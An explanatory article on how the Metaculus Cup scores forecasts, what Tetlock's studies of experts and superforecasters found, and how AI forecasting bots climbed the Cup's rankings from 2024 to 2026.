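# What commentators made of AI winning the 2026 Metaculus Cup

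## How the Metaculus Cup works and how forecasts are scored

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament that the website Metaculus runs three times a year. Entrants, who may be people or computer programs, assign probabilities to future events, and Metaculus ranks them by accuracy once the outcomes are known. In September 2026 an AI forecasting system reportedly won. *The Economist* treated the win as a sign that AI had caught up with humans in one more kind of thinking. In the same week Tim Harford, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, asked whether we should let AI forecast for us. He based his argument on a different test, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI forecasts with those of the public and of elite human forecasters. Both commentators rely on some standard for judging one forecast better than another, and that standard is less obvious than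 it seems.

### Probability forecasts

Most everyday predictions are too vague to check. In its introduction for beginners, Metaculus turns the remark that there is a "big risk of recession sometime soon" into a forecast of a 60% chance that the US enters a recession in the next 12 months.

A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If the year passes without a recession, that doesn't prove the 60% forecast wrong, because it gave a 40% chance of no recession. A recession wouldn't prove it right either, since someone who had said 30% also allowed for one.

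You can check a forecaster's probabilities by looking at a large number of forecasts. Of all the events given a 60% chance, for example, about 60% should have happened. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. It isn't enough on its own. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help you decide whether to take an umbrella today. A good forecaster also moves in the right direction, towards 0% or 100%, when the evidence allows it.

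In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a hit rate of 85% means nothing until you know how hard the questions were, since anyone can predict sunrises. He concludes that we can only match forecasters against each other and see who does better, which is what the Cup does.

### The tournament

Metaculus developed the Cup from an earlier series of quarterly tournaments. It has spring, summer and fall editions, each about four months long. Metaculus posts about four new questions for inspection every Friday and opens them for forecasts the following Monday. It adds extra questions when news breaks. Each edition has roughly 50 to 60 questions on politics, economics, science and culture. Many close within weeks, while a few stay open all season.

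According to Astral Codex Ten, questions in recent Cups included "Who will win the upcoming Nepali elections?" and "Will the US attack Iran?" One in the summer 2025 Cup was whether Thailand would have a military coup before September. Some questions are yes-or-no, some offer several options, and others require a number or a date, for which forecasters spread probability over a range.

The prize pool is small, about $5,000. When Metaculus announced the series, part of that money was for the ten best comments, which could win even if they pointed to the wrong outcome. The current edition runs from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027 and adds $2,500 if the combined forecast of all participants beats that of a guest, Kiko Llaneras.

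Bots can't win the Cup's prizes, because the competition rules (Metaculus, 2025) exclude automated systems from prizes unless a particular competition allows it. Bots can still enter and appear on the leaderboard, and Metaculus recommends the Cup to developers as a way to measure a bot against people. The same rules let human entrants use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decision, so people on the leaderboard may have used AI.

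### From a probability to a score

The simplest widely used measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the probability, and square the gap. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. You then average over all the questions. Lower is better: a perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (An older version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments made forecasting skill famous, used that one, so scores from that work look worse than they are beside modern ones.)

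Squaring the gap encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Saying 80% gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while saying 90% or 70% gives a worse score of 0.17. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Many plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers one that awards you the probability you gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, if you were asked whether a fair die will land on six, you would average 0.72 by giving the true chance of 17%, and 0.80 by saying 5%.

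Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus prefers it because it is more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting rare, consequential events is a large part of the site's purpose. The log score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

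Ranking in the Cup rests on the peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus gives the formula as

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − ln *GM*)

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and *GM* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave it (multiply the *n* probabilities together and take the *n*th root). Say you put 80% on an event, the others' geometric mean is 60%, and the event happens. You earn 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. The table shows what various forecasts would earn if every other entrant said exactly 60%.

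| Your forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −18 | +22 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | +29 | −69 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 | +46 | −208 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | +50 | −369 |

The entrants' peer scores on each question add up to zero, so a score of zero is average. This adjusts for difficulty, since nobody gains much from a question that everyone got right. It also means that a peer score can only be interpreted relative to the other entrants, because twenty points a question is harder to earn against professionals than against casual players.

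### Why turning up matters

A Cup forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and Metaculus averages its score over the whole time the question is open. Metaculus illustrates this with a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes. The example uses the baseline score, which is similar to the peer score but compares a forecast with a flat 50% instead of with other people's forecasts. A forecaster who skips day one, says 40% on day two, raises it to 70% on day three, leaves it there on day four and says 80% on day five scores 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. A correct forecast made only on the last day would earn a fifth of what it would have earned if it had stood for all five days.

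If an event happens early, the remaining days count as zeros in the score. This frustrates forecasters who were right, but without it players could exploit a question like "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, so a player could start near 100% and lower the forecast as the deadline approached.

Metaculus then adds up each entrant's peer scores over all the questions, giving less weight to questions that overlap heavily with others. An unanswered question contributes zero, which is the average score, so skipping questions helps poor forecasters and hurts good ones. Someone who averages 25 points on ten questions finishes with 250, while someone who averages 10 points on fifty finishes with 500. Prize money is proportional to the square of the total, so skipping questions reduces a good forecaster's prize by an even larger proportion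 than it reduces their score.

Metaculus sums scores rather than averaging them because a high average over a few questions may be luck. For example, in the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, its programme of bot tournaments, a bot from the company FutureSearch had an average good enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and came 41st.

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the Cup had 551 participants in summer 2025, 539 in fall 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026. Of these, 51, 42 and 54 respectively forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Finishing in the top 5% may therefore mean little more than having kept forecasting, and the real contest is among a few dozen participants. The scoring system also suits software. A program can answer every question soon after it opens and update its forecasts at any hour, so it can outrank a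 person who is somewhat more accurate but has to fit forecasting around a job.

Luck still affects the ranking after 50 or 60 questions. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows the summer leaderboard on August 20, with 661 points for first place and 621 for second. By the table above, one wrong forecast of 99%, held for as long as the question was open, would subtract more than half of the leader's total.

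### Which humans?

"AI beats humans" can mean beating any of at least four kinds of opponent. The weakest is the ordinary participant, anyone with a free account and an interest in the news.

The Community Prediction, which combines everybody's forecasts, is much stronger. On a yes-or-no question, it is the median forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more. It beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it because individual errors tend to cancel out and the median moves whenever enough people react to news. Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction averages 12.9 peer points a question and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus hides it for the first part of many tournament questions because forecasters could otherwise easily get a decent score by copying it.

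Metaculus also pays Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their excellent forecasting records and clear explanations of their reasoning. Ten of them make up the human side of FutureEval, answering some of the bots' questions in private so that no bot can copy them.

Superforecasters are a separate group of people whom Tetlock's tournaments identified as exceptionally accurate, or whom the company Good Judgment has since certified. ForecastBench uses them as its top human standard. Writers often confuse the two labels, and Astral Codex Ten calls the Pros "top professional superforecasters". Someone could belong to both groups, but an AI's result against one group doesn't establish how it would do against the other.

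To compare the Pros with the bots, Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median on yes-or-no questions, and computes a head-to-head score, which is a peer score with only one opponent. If the bot team says 70%, the Pro team says 80% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) explains that zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative number means the Pros did better. Unlike the Cup, this comparison uses only the forecasts standing when a question closes, so constant updating earns no points and the comparison is a cleaner measure of judgment.

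### What a bot does

A forecasting bot is a program that submits forecasts without a person deciding each one. The rules of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the bots-only contest, describe this as "No human in the loop". A bot usually uses an ordinary large language model of the kind that runs ChatGPT or Claude. Code called a scaffold directs the model's searches and reasoning and combines its answers.

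The simple bots that Metaculus builds as a benchmark illustrate the whole forecasting process. The program fetches a question and the detailed rules for how it will resolve, then searches for news. It passes the results to the model with about thirty lines of instructions. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives its probability as a percentage. The program repeats the forecast five times and submits a combination of the answers.

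Stronger bots do more at each step. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, a leading bot, runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Metaculus repeats this description without vouching for what makes the bot good. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system estimated 7%, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and $8 in credits.

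Some developers also adjust the bot's forecast, either by using past results to correct for consistent underconfidence or overconfidence, or by capping it to keep it within set limits. In a survey after the fall 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus found that 38% of the prize winners did this. If a bot misreads a date and treats an open question as settled, it can lose 369 points with a 99% forecast. A 95% cap would reduce the loss to 208.

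## Tetlock's studies of experts and superforecasters, 1984 to 2015

Tim Harford's column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) begins in the 1980s, when highly credentialed analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. They differed so widely that it raised the question of what the word "expert" meant. Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions to find out, and then four years in a tournament to see whether anyone could do better.

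Tetlock began studying expert prediction by chance. In 1983 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, recruited the young psychologist to a committee on relations with the Soviet Union. Liberals and conservatives each had a theory of how the Soviets would react to American policy. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and took the country in a direction neither side had predicted. As Tetlock (2012) recalls in *How to Win at Forecasting*, virtually everybody had a compelling explanation afterwards. People could learn from events only what they were already inclined to believe. Their theories could be tested only if someone wrote down the predictions beforehand.

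### Twenty years of expert predictions

Tetlock ran the first small tournaments in the mid-1980s and finished the study in 2003. The participants were 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, including academics, journalists and intelligence analysts. Many were wary, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity.

A typical question offered three possible futures. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to ten. A seven for the middle range, a two for the upper and a one for the lower amounted to forecasts of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tetlock ended up with 82,361 forecasts. (Some accounts, including Tetlock's own, give 28,000 or 29,000, probably because they count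 the three numbers on each question as one prediction.)

Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, and the journalist Dan Gardner later helped him popularize them. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. The average expert was also slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models were more accurate than everybody.

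Much of the experts' error came from overconfidence. When they were 80% or 90% sure of something, they were often right only 60% or 70% of the time. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of those they had considered sure things did not.

Few of the experts reconsidered their views when their forecasts failed. Some who had expected the Soviet Union to survive told Tetlock that it would have survived if the plotters of the coup against Gorbachev had been better organized. Others who had predicted that Canada would break up said it was just a matter of time.

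### What the chimpanzee comparison measures

The study is best known for comparing experts with a hypothetical dart-throwing chimpanzee, a phrase Scott Alexander described on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, as "a flashier way of saying 'random'". Darts thrown blindly at three options would hit each about equally often, so the chimpanzee's forecast amounts to 33% for each.

An expert can lose to that forecast and still know something. An expert who picks the right outcome out of three half the time is doing well above chance. But if this expert always claims to be certain, their average score on the older Brier scale, summed over all three outcomes, is 1.0, which is worse than the chimp's 0.67. With the same knowledge, the expert could have put 50% on the favourite and 25% on each of the others, averaged 0.63 and beaten the chimp.

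The average also conceals a large difference between types of expert. Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line of Greek poetry saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite idea to many subjects and were quick to call an event certain or impossible. When explaining a forecast, they were more likely to write "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources, changed direction mid-argument and readily said "maybe".

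Among Tetlock's experts, the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea, forecast clearly worse than random guessing. The foxes, who drew on many ideas, did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than a rule that simply predicted more of the same. The two groups did not differ in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

Hedgehogs are worse forecasters on average, but they make better television guests. In the 2017 Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years. The other sees some sources of instability and some powerful forces against change, and thinks the most likely outcome is that nothing much happens. The producer invites the first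 guest, who is the hedgehog.

Tetlock also found that it was very hard for political analysts to do appreciably better than chance when forecasting more than about a year ahead. A single average over short and long forecasts therefore understates experts' accuracy on near events, such as an election next spring, and overstates it for the next decade.

The short version of the finding nevertheless spread most widely. The Journal of Accountancy wrote that the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys. During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove said that Britain had had enough of experts and cited the book as grounds for doubting them. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

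Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, sums up one lesson of Tetlock's book as "While experts are bad, others are worse." Collins also relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the test was harsh on experts. If a researcher compares experts with chance but leaves out questions with obvious answers, the experts get no credit for the large amount they know that a chimp guessing at random doesn't.

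Tetlock came to see another limitation of the study, which measured how experts normally behave and gave them little reason to try harder. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that it had no formal competition and no public winners or losers. The experts also worked alone. The study did not show how accurate people could be if they practised, talked to one another and knew they were being scored.

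### The Good Judgment Project

People in the US intelligence agencies read the book. The agencies had recently missed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had then reported weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, set up a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a fellow psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

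The questions were narrower than those in the first study and had closer deadlines. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most looked between a month and a year ahead, and that the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. It is therefore risky to conclude that volunteers succeeded where experts had failed, since the volunteers mostly forecast over time spans where Tetlock had already found some foresight.

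The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Its forecasters needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American, 83% were men, and they were paid $150 for the first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project ran its tournament entry as an experiment. It began the first year with 2,246 people and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and different ways of working.

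The training took about 45 minutes. Its more effective version taught people to start with how often the event had occurred in a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. It also taught them to average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some traded on prediction markets, and others joined teams of up to 25, who shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning on a website. The teams did better than the people working alone, even though independent errors tend to cancel out and groups can talk themselves into a shared mistake. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz and colleagues later analysed the teams' conversations and found that the more cooperative teams were more accurate, as were those that reasoned more explicitly about probability.

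Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an advantage of about 10% over no training, and teams or markets with about 10% over working alone. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about another 10% of the lead over rival research groups. The largest gain, 35%, came from statistics, particularly from replacing a plain average of everyone's forecasts with a more sophisticated way of combining them. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

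The combination gave more weight to some forecasters than to others and discounted older forecasts. It then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explains this last step with the example of the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Suppose several advisers each tell the president that there is a 75% chance bin Laden is in a certain compound. If they have all seen the same evidence, the probability is 75%. But if one has satellite images, another has intercepted phone calls and a third has a spy on the ground, each has a separate reason to believe it, and the probability should be higher.

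Statisticians call this adjustment extremizing. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and squaring the odds gives 9 to 1, or 90%. A power smaller than two would move the forecast less. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which you can estimate from a tournament with hundreds of questions. According to Tetlock, the real estimates from President Obama's advisers ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%, but Obama moved toward 50%, saying that it sounded like a coin flip.

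The project won the competition with these methods. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat a simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other research teams by 40%.

### The superforecasters

After the first year, the project chose 60 of its best performers, roughly the top 2%, taking five from each of its twelve experimental groups. It called them superforecasters and divided them into five elite teams.

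Experts whom the project consulted disagreed about whether this would work. Some expected the chosen forecasters to fall back towards the average. If thousands of people call coin tosses, the best 2% will have an impressive record by luck, but they will do no better than anyone else the next year. The superforecasters instead pulled further ahead in the second year.

The table gives average Brier scores from that year for questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use the older scale, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

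| Second-year group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone were barely more accurate than chance when a question opened. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last, when much of the uncertainty had gone. The superforecasters' error scores were about a third lower than those of ordinary trained teams in the first and middle periods, and less than half as high in the last week. They were better calibrated, but much of their advantage came from telling likely events from unlikely ones and adjusting their probabilities accordingly.

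Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions on each question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project gave them a flattering title and talented colleagues at the same time, so its results can't show how much of their performance came from ability and how much from encouragement. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask how well the superforecasters would have done without the label.

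The project's methods did not help with every surprise. In the first year, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates over time. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, roughly the score for a constant forecast of 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

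### The dispute over question choice and timing

Forecasters in the tournament could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone who picked easy questions, or waited until the answer was nearly obvious, would look more skilful than someone who took on hard questions early.

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the project's first two years. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the exam questions. Once they accounted for differences in question difficulty, the benefits of teams and training shrank or largely disappeared, and in some cases turned into harm. They also found that strategic responding distinguished superforecasters from other forecasters, which makes it hard to say what explains the superforecasters'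 accuracy.

Mellers rejects the conclusion. Her research proposal, *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, argues that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills that an accurate forecaster needs. The original team had already compared forecasters with others who answered the same question, and had checked that the benefits of teams and training remained after adjusting for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers and Tetlock had also worked with Merkle, Steyvers and others on *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), which examines whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions.

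Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. An intelligence agency that wants the best available forecast every morning should value a forecaster who keeps checking the news. Researchers who want to know whether a 45-minute course improves people's judgment need to give everyone the same questions at the same time. Mellers has proposed running that experiment jointly with the critics, and the Mack Institute at Wharton lists it as a funded proposal. Until there are results, the estimates of 10% for training and 10% for teams deserve less confidence than they usually get.

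The superforecasters' lead is harder to dismiss. On average, each answered 95 questions in a year when 114 counted towards the scores, so they had little room to pick easy ones. They were already well ahead in the first week, before waiting could have helped them much. Other researchers have also found lasting differences between forecasters. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu took account of how long before the outcome each forecast was made, and describe forecasting skill as a stable trait.

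### What the studies established

The two studies showed that forecasting accuracy can be measured, even on questions about coups and wars, if people state probabilities and deadlines. Psychologists can also partly predict who will forecast well. People who score higher on intelligence tests before a tournament consistently tend to do better in it, and *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) develops short tests to find good forecasters without waiting months or years for results.

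Credentials are a poor substitute for a record of scored forecasts. Tetlock often compares Thomas Friedman, the well-known *New York Times* columnist, with Bill Flack, a superforecaster and retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Flack has a documented score on hundreds of questions. Nobody knows how good a forecaster Friedman is, because columns full of "could" and "might" can't be scored. When Tetlock and Gardner invited well-known pundits to join a tournament, more than 90% declined, and a few would agree only if they could remain anonymous.

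Some people are reliably better at forecasting than others, and they needn't be famous or specialists in the subject. Tetlock and Gardner popularized this conclusion in *Superforecasting* (2015). The publisher's blurb adds that superforecasters outperform professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. The two papers from 2014 show superforecasters beating other volunteers and rival research teams, but don't compare them with those analysts.

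Superforecasters have shown that they can forecast perhaps one or two years ahead at most, according to Gardner's *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026). Whether they can anticipate rare disasters is unknown, because such events happen too seldom to provide a test. An AI system that equals superforecasters on questions of a few months has therefore matched the best human record, but that record provides little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

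## How AI climbed the Cup's rankings, and what people expected, 2024 to August 2026

At the end of 2024, no AI had placed in the top 100 of a major forecasting tournament, according to an *Atlantic* article that Gardner quotes. By spring 2026, a bot had come third in the Metaculus Cup. Skilled forecasters tried several times to predict this rise, and most underestimated it.

Early in 2025, Metaculus entered two simple bots of its own in the Quarterly Cup, the forerunner of today's tournament. Both followed the same instructions, but one used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other used o1, a newer model that reasoned at length before answering. Partway through, they ranked 277th and 299th. Metaculus asked its Pro Forecasters for the chance that one of its bots would finish in the top 100. They estimated 0.7%, while a group of bots estimated 81%.

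The o1 bot, which had been 299th, finished 25th out of 617. The bots beat the Pros on that question by about 475 points under the head-to-head formula, 100 × ln(0.81/0.007). Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* explains that the bots had failed to find their current rank and were optimistic about AI progress, while the Pros had looked up the early standings and relied on them too much.

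The o1 bot also gained places from a Cup question that asked entrants to predict the rank of the better of the two bots, according to Ben Wilson and John Bash in Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. The o1 bot was 34th when the question resolved. It had forecast its own performance much better than the other entrants had, and the points lifted it to 25th. Wilson and Bash warn against treating it as more accurate than 95% of people, partly because some entrants had answered only one question. The GPT-4o bot finished near the bottom.

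### From eighth place to third

Mantic, a London start-up founded in 2024, made the next advance. Its bot came 8th out of 549 in the summer 2025 Cup (Metaculus later counted 551 entrants) and was the first to reach the top ten. When the tournament opened, participants predicted that the best bot would score 40% of the top humans' average, but Mantic's scored more than 80%.

The 60 questions covered the front line in Ukraine, the winner of the Tour de France, the opening weekend of *Superman* and whether Elon Musk and Donald Trump would publicly disparage each other. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's chief executive, told *The Atlantic* he worried that some lucky guesses had produced the result. Mantic entered a new version in the fall, which came fourth.

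Mantic's bot also finished ahead of the Community Prediction, which had been five places above it in the summer. Few individual forecasters beat the Community Prediction, so this is more impressive than the bot's rank. Mantic's *The world's most accurate AI predictions* reports that six pro forecasters also finished below the bot. In spring 2026 another company, Preseen, came third behind two humans in a field twice as large.

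The table sets these results beside those of Metaculus' own simple bots.

| Edition | Entrants | Entrants who forecast on over three-quarters of questions | Best specialised bot | Metaculus' simple bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 617 | – | – | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | 8th (Mantic) | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | 4th (Mantic) | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | 3rd (Preseen) | 33rd |

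A simple bot could finish in the top 3% to 7% of the whole field just by answering every question competently. But among entrants who forecast on most questions, the simple bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54, below the middle each time.

The simple bot used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same news service in summer and fall 2025, yet its rank changed by 14 places. A rise from eighth to fourth, or from fourth to third, could therefore easily be luck. The gap between the specialised and simple bots is harder to attribute to luck, because it was at least 19 places in three consecutive editions. Some of the gap comes from using whichever specialised bot did best for the comparison, but Mantic's bot did well twice.

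### What the specialised bots add

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, is one of the most detailed public descriptions of a specialised forecaster. To answer a yes-or-no question, the system starts several AI agents that research it separately. Each agent chooses its next search based on what its previous search found, whereas Metaculus' simple bots retrieve some news once and then forecast.

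Several agents are needed because any single attempt is unreliable. One agent may miss an important article, and another may rely on the wrong historical rate. Averaging their forecasts removes much of this error, and Alur and colleagues found the plain average surprisingly hard to beat. When they had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor that finds where the agents disagree, runs further searches to resolve those disagreements, and then gives a probability.

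The last step corrects language models' tendency to hedge. A model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Alur and colleagues suspect this tendency comes from the training that makes chatbots agreeable to users. They correct it with a formula called Platt scaling, which they show is a general form of extremizing, the adjustment the Good Judgment Project applied to its human crowds.

Early evidence on whether such additions help was mixed. In the bots-only contest of early 2025, Twsummerbot, a hobbyist's program that used GPT-4o and let it decide which tools to use, came 8th, while Metaculus' simple bot with the same model came 44th out of 45. But Wilson and Bash found that most prize winners didn't stand out like this from a simple bot with the same model. The model mattered more. Metaculus' GPT-4o bot had come 4th in the contest of summer 2024 and 17th in the next one, so its fall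 to 44th suggests that better models quickly overtook it.

By fall 2025, most competitors were using top models, and Metaculus's main conclusion from a survey of 39 developers was that the scaffold made more of a difference. Prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. The top five bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 peer points a question. Since the leading models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth roughly nine months of progress. That estimate is probably too high, because luck likely contributed to the top five bots' results.

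Mantic's website has an example of how the extra research can help. In June 2025, forecasters had to predict whether BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, would invite a new member at its upcoming summit. For much of the month the Metaculus community put the chance at about 70%, since the group had recently been expanding. Mantic stayed around 20%. Its bot had found that only two of 16 earlier summits had produced an invitation, and that Brazil, the host, was against one. The community's forecast fell sharply after a commenter also discovered Brazil's position, and BRICS did not invite a new member.

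If you forecast 20% and everyone else forecasts 70% for as long as the question is open, you earn about 98 peer points if the event doesn't happen. Finding a document two weeks before the crowd can therefore earn many points. Mantic chose this example to sell its product, though, and its website is unlikely to show its failures.

### When people expected parity

On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast in July 2024, the American election forecaster Nate Silver said AI would take at least 10 to 15 years to catch up with superforecasters. Cowen said two to three. They returned to the subject a year later, in a conversation that New Savanna (2025) transcribes. Silver thought his old estimate was "probably about right" and that AI had progressed a little more slowly than expected. Cowen said one to two years, and pointed out that this was the same prediction. Both of Cowen's estimates put the date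 between mid-2026 and mid-2027, while Silver's put it in 2034 at the earliest.

Deger Turan, Metaculus's chief executive, expected parity in 2029. In September 2024, Metaculus (2024) opened a question on when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. By January 2025 the median answer was July 2027, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen before February 2026, but only 14 people had taken part.

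The evidence soon favoured the shorter estimates. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* presented new ForecastBench results as a test of the two podcast predictions. Cowen reported the result with some satisfaction in Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), adding that Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, had relayed the institute's best guess of "sometime in 2026". By February 2026, Gardner was extending the institute's trend line to December and feeling "a little dizzy".

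Whether AI has matched human forecasters depends on which humans it is compared with. In July 2026, the first month of Cowen's window, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. But in every comparison Metaculus had published by May, a team of its Pros had clearly beaten the best bots. Even if the Pros stay ahead for another year or two, Silver's estimate will have been far too long and Cowen's close.

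In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15% chance of winning the Cup's summer edition and a 95% chance of winning an edition before 2030. A bot then reportedly won the summer edition. Events given a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But together with the 0.7% chance given to a top-100 finish and the low expectations for the best bot in summer 2025, it looks like a habit of underestimating AI.

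### Scott Alexander's case that AI superforecasters have arrived

The 15% figure comes from Scott Alexander's July essay on Astral Codex Ten, which started a long argument. At a prediction market conference, Alexander had met the founder of Preseen, who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls, and Alexander believed both claims.

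The essay also used Metaculus's scale for comparing models, on which GPT-4o scores zero and the Pros scored about 36. Alexander extended the trend for ordinary models to July 2026, added nine months of progress for a good scaffold, and estimated that the best bots would score about 31. At 0.9 points a month, they would close the remaining gap in about six months. Alexander considered Preseen's third place in the Cup, behind two humans, a "statistical dead heat".

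Rankings fluctuate a lot between editions. Midway through the summer edition, Preseen's bot was 40th, and only two of the spring's ten best human finishers were in the top ten again. Each edition has about fifty questions, so Alexander was right that nobody could confidently say whether the best bots or the best people were better. The results are compatible with a modest lead for either side, so they aren't quite evidence that the two were equal.

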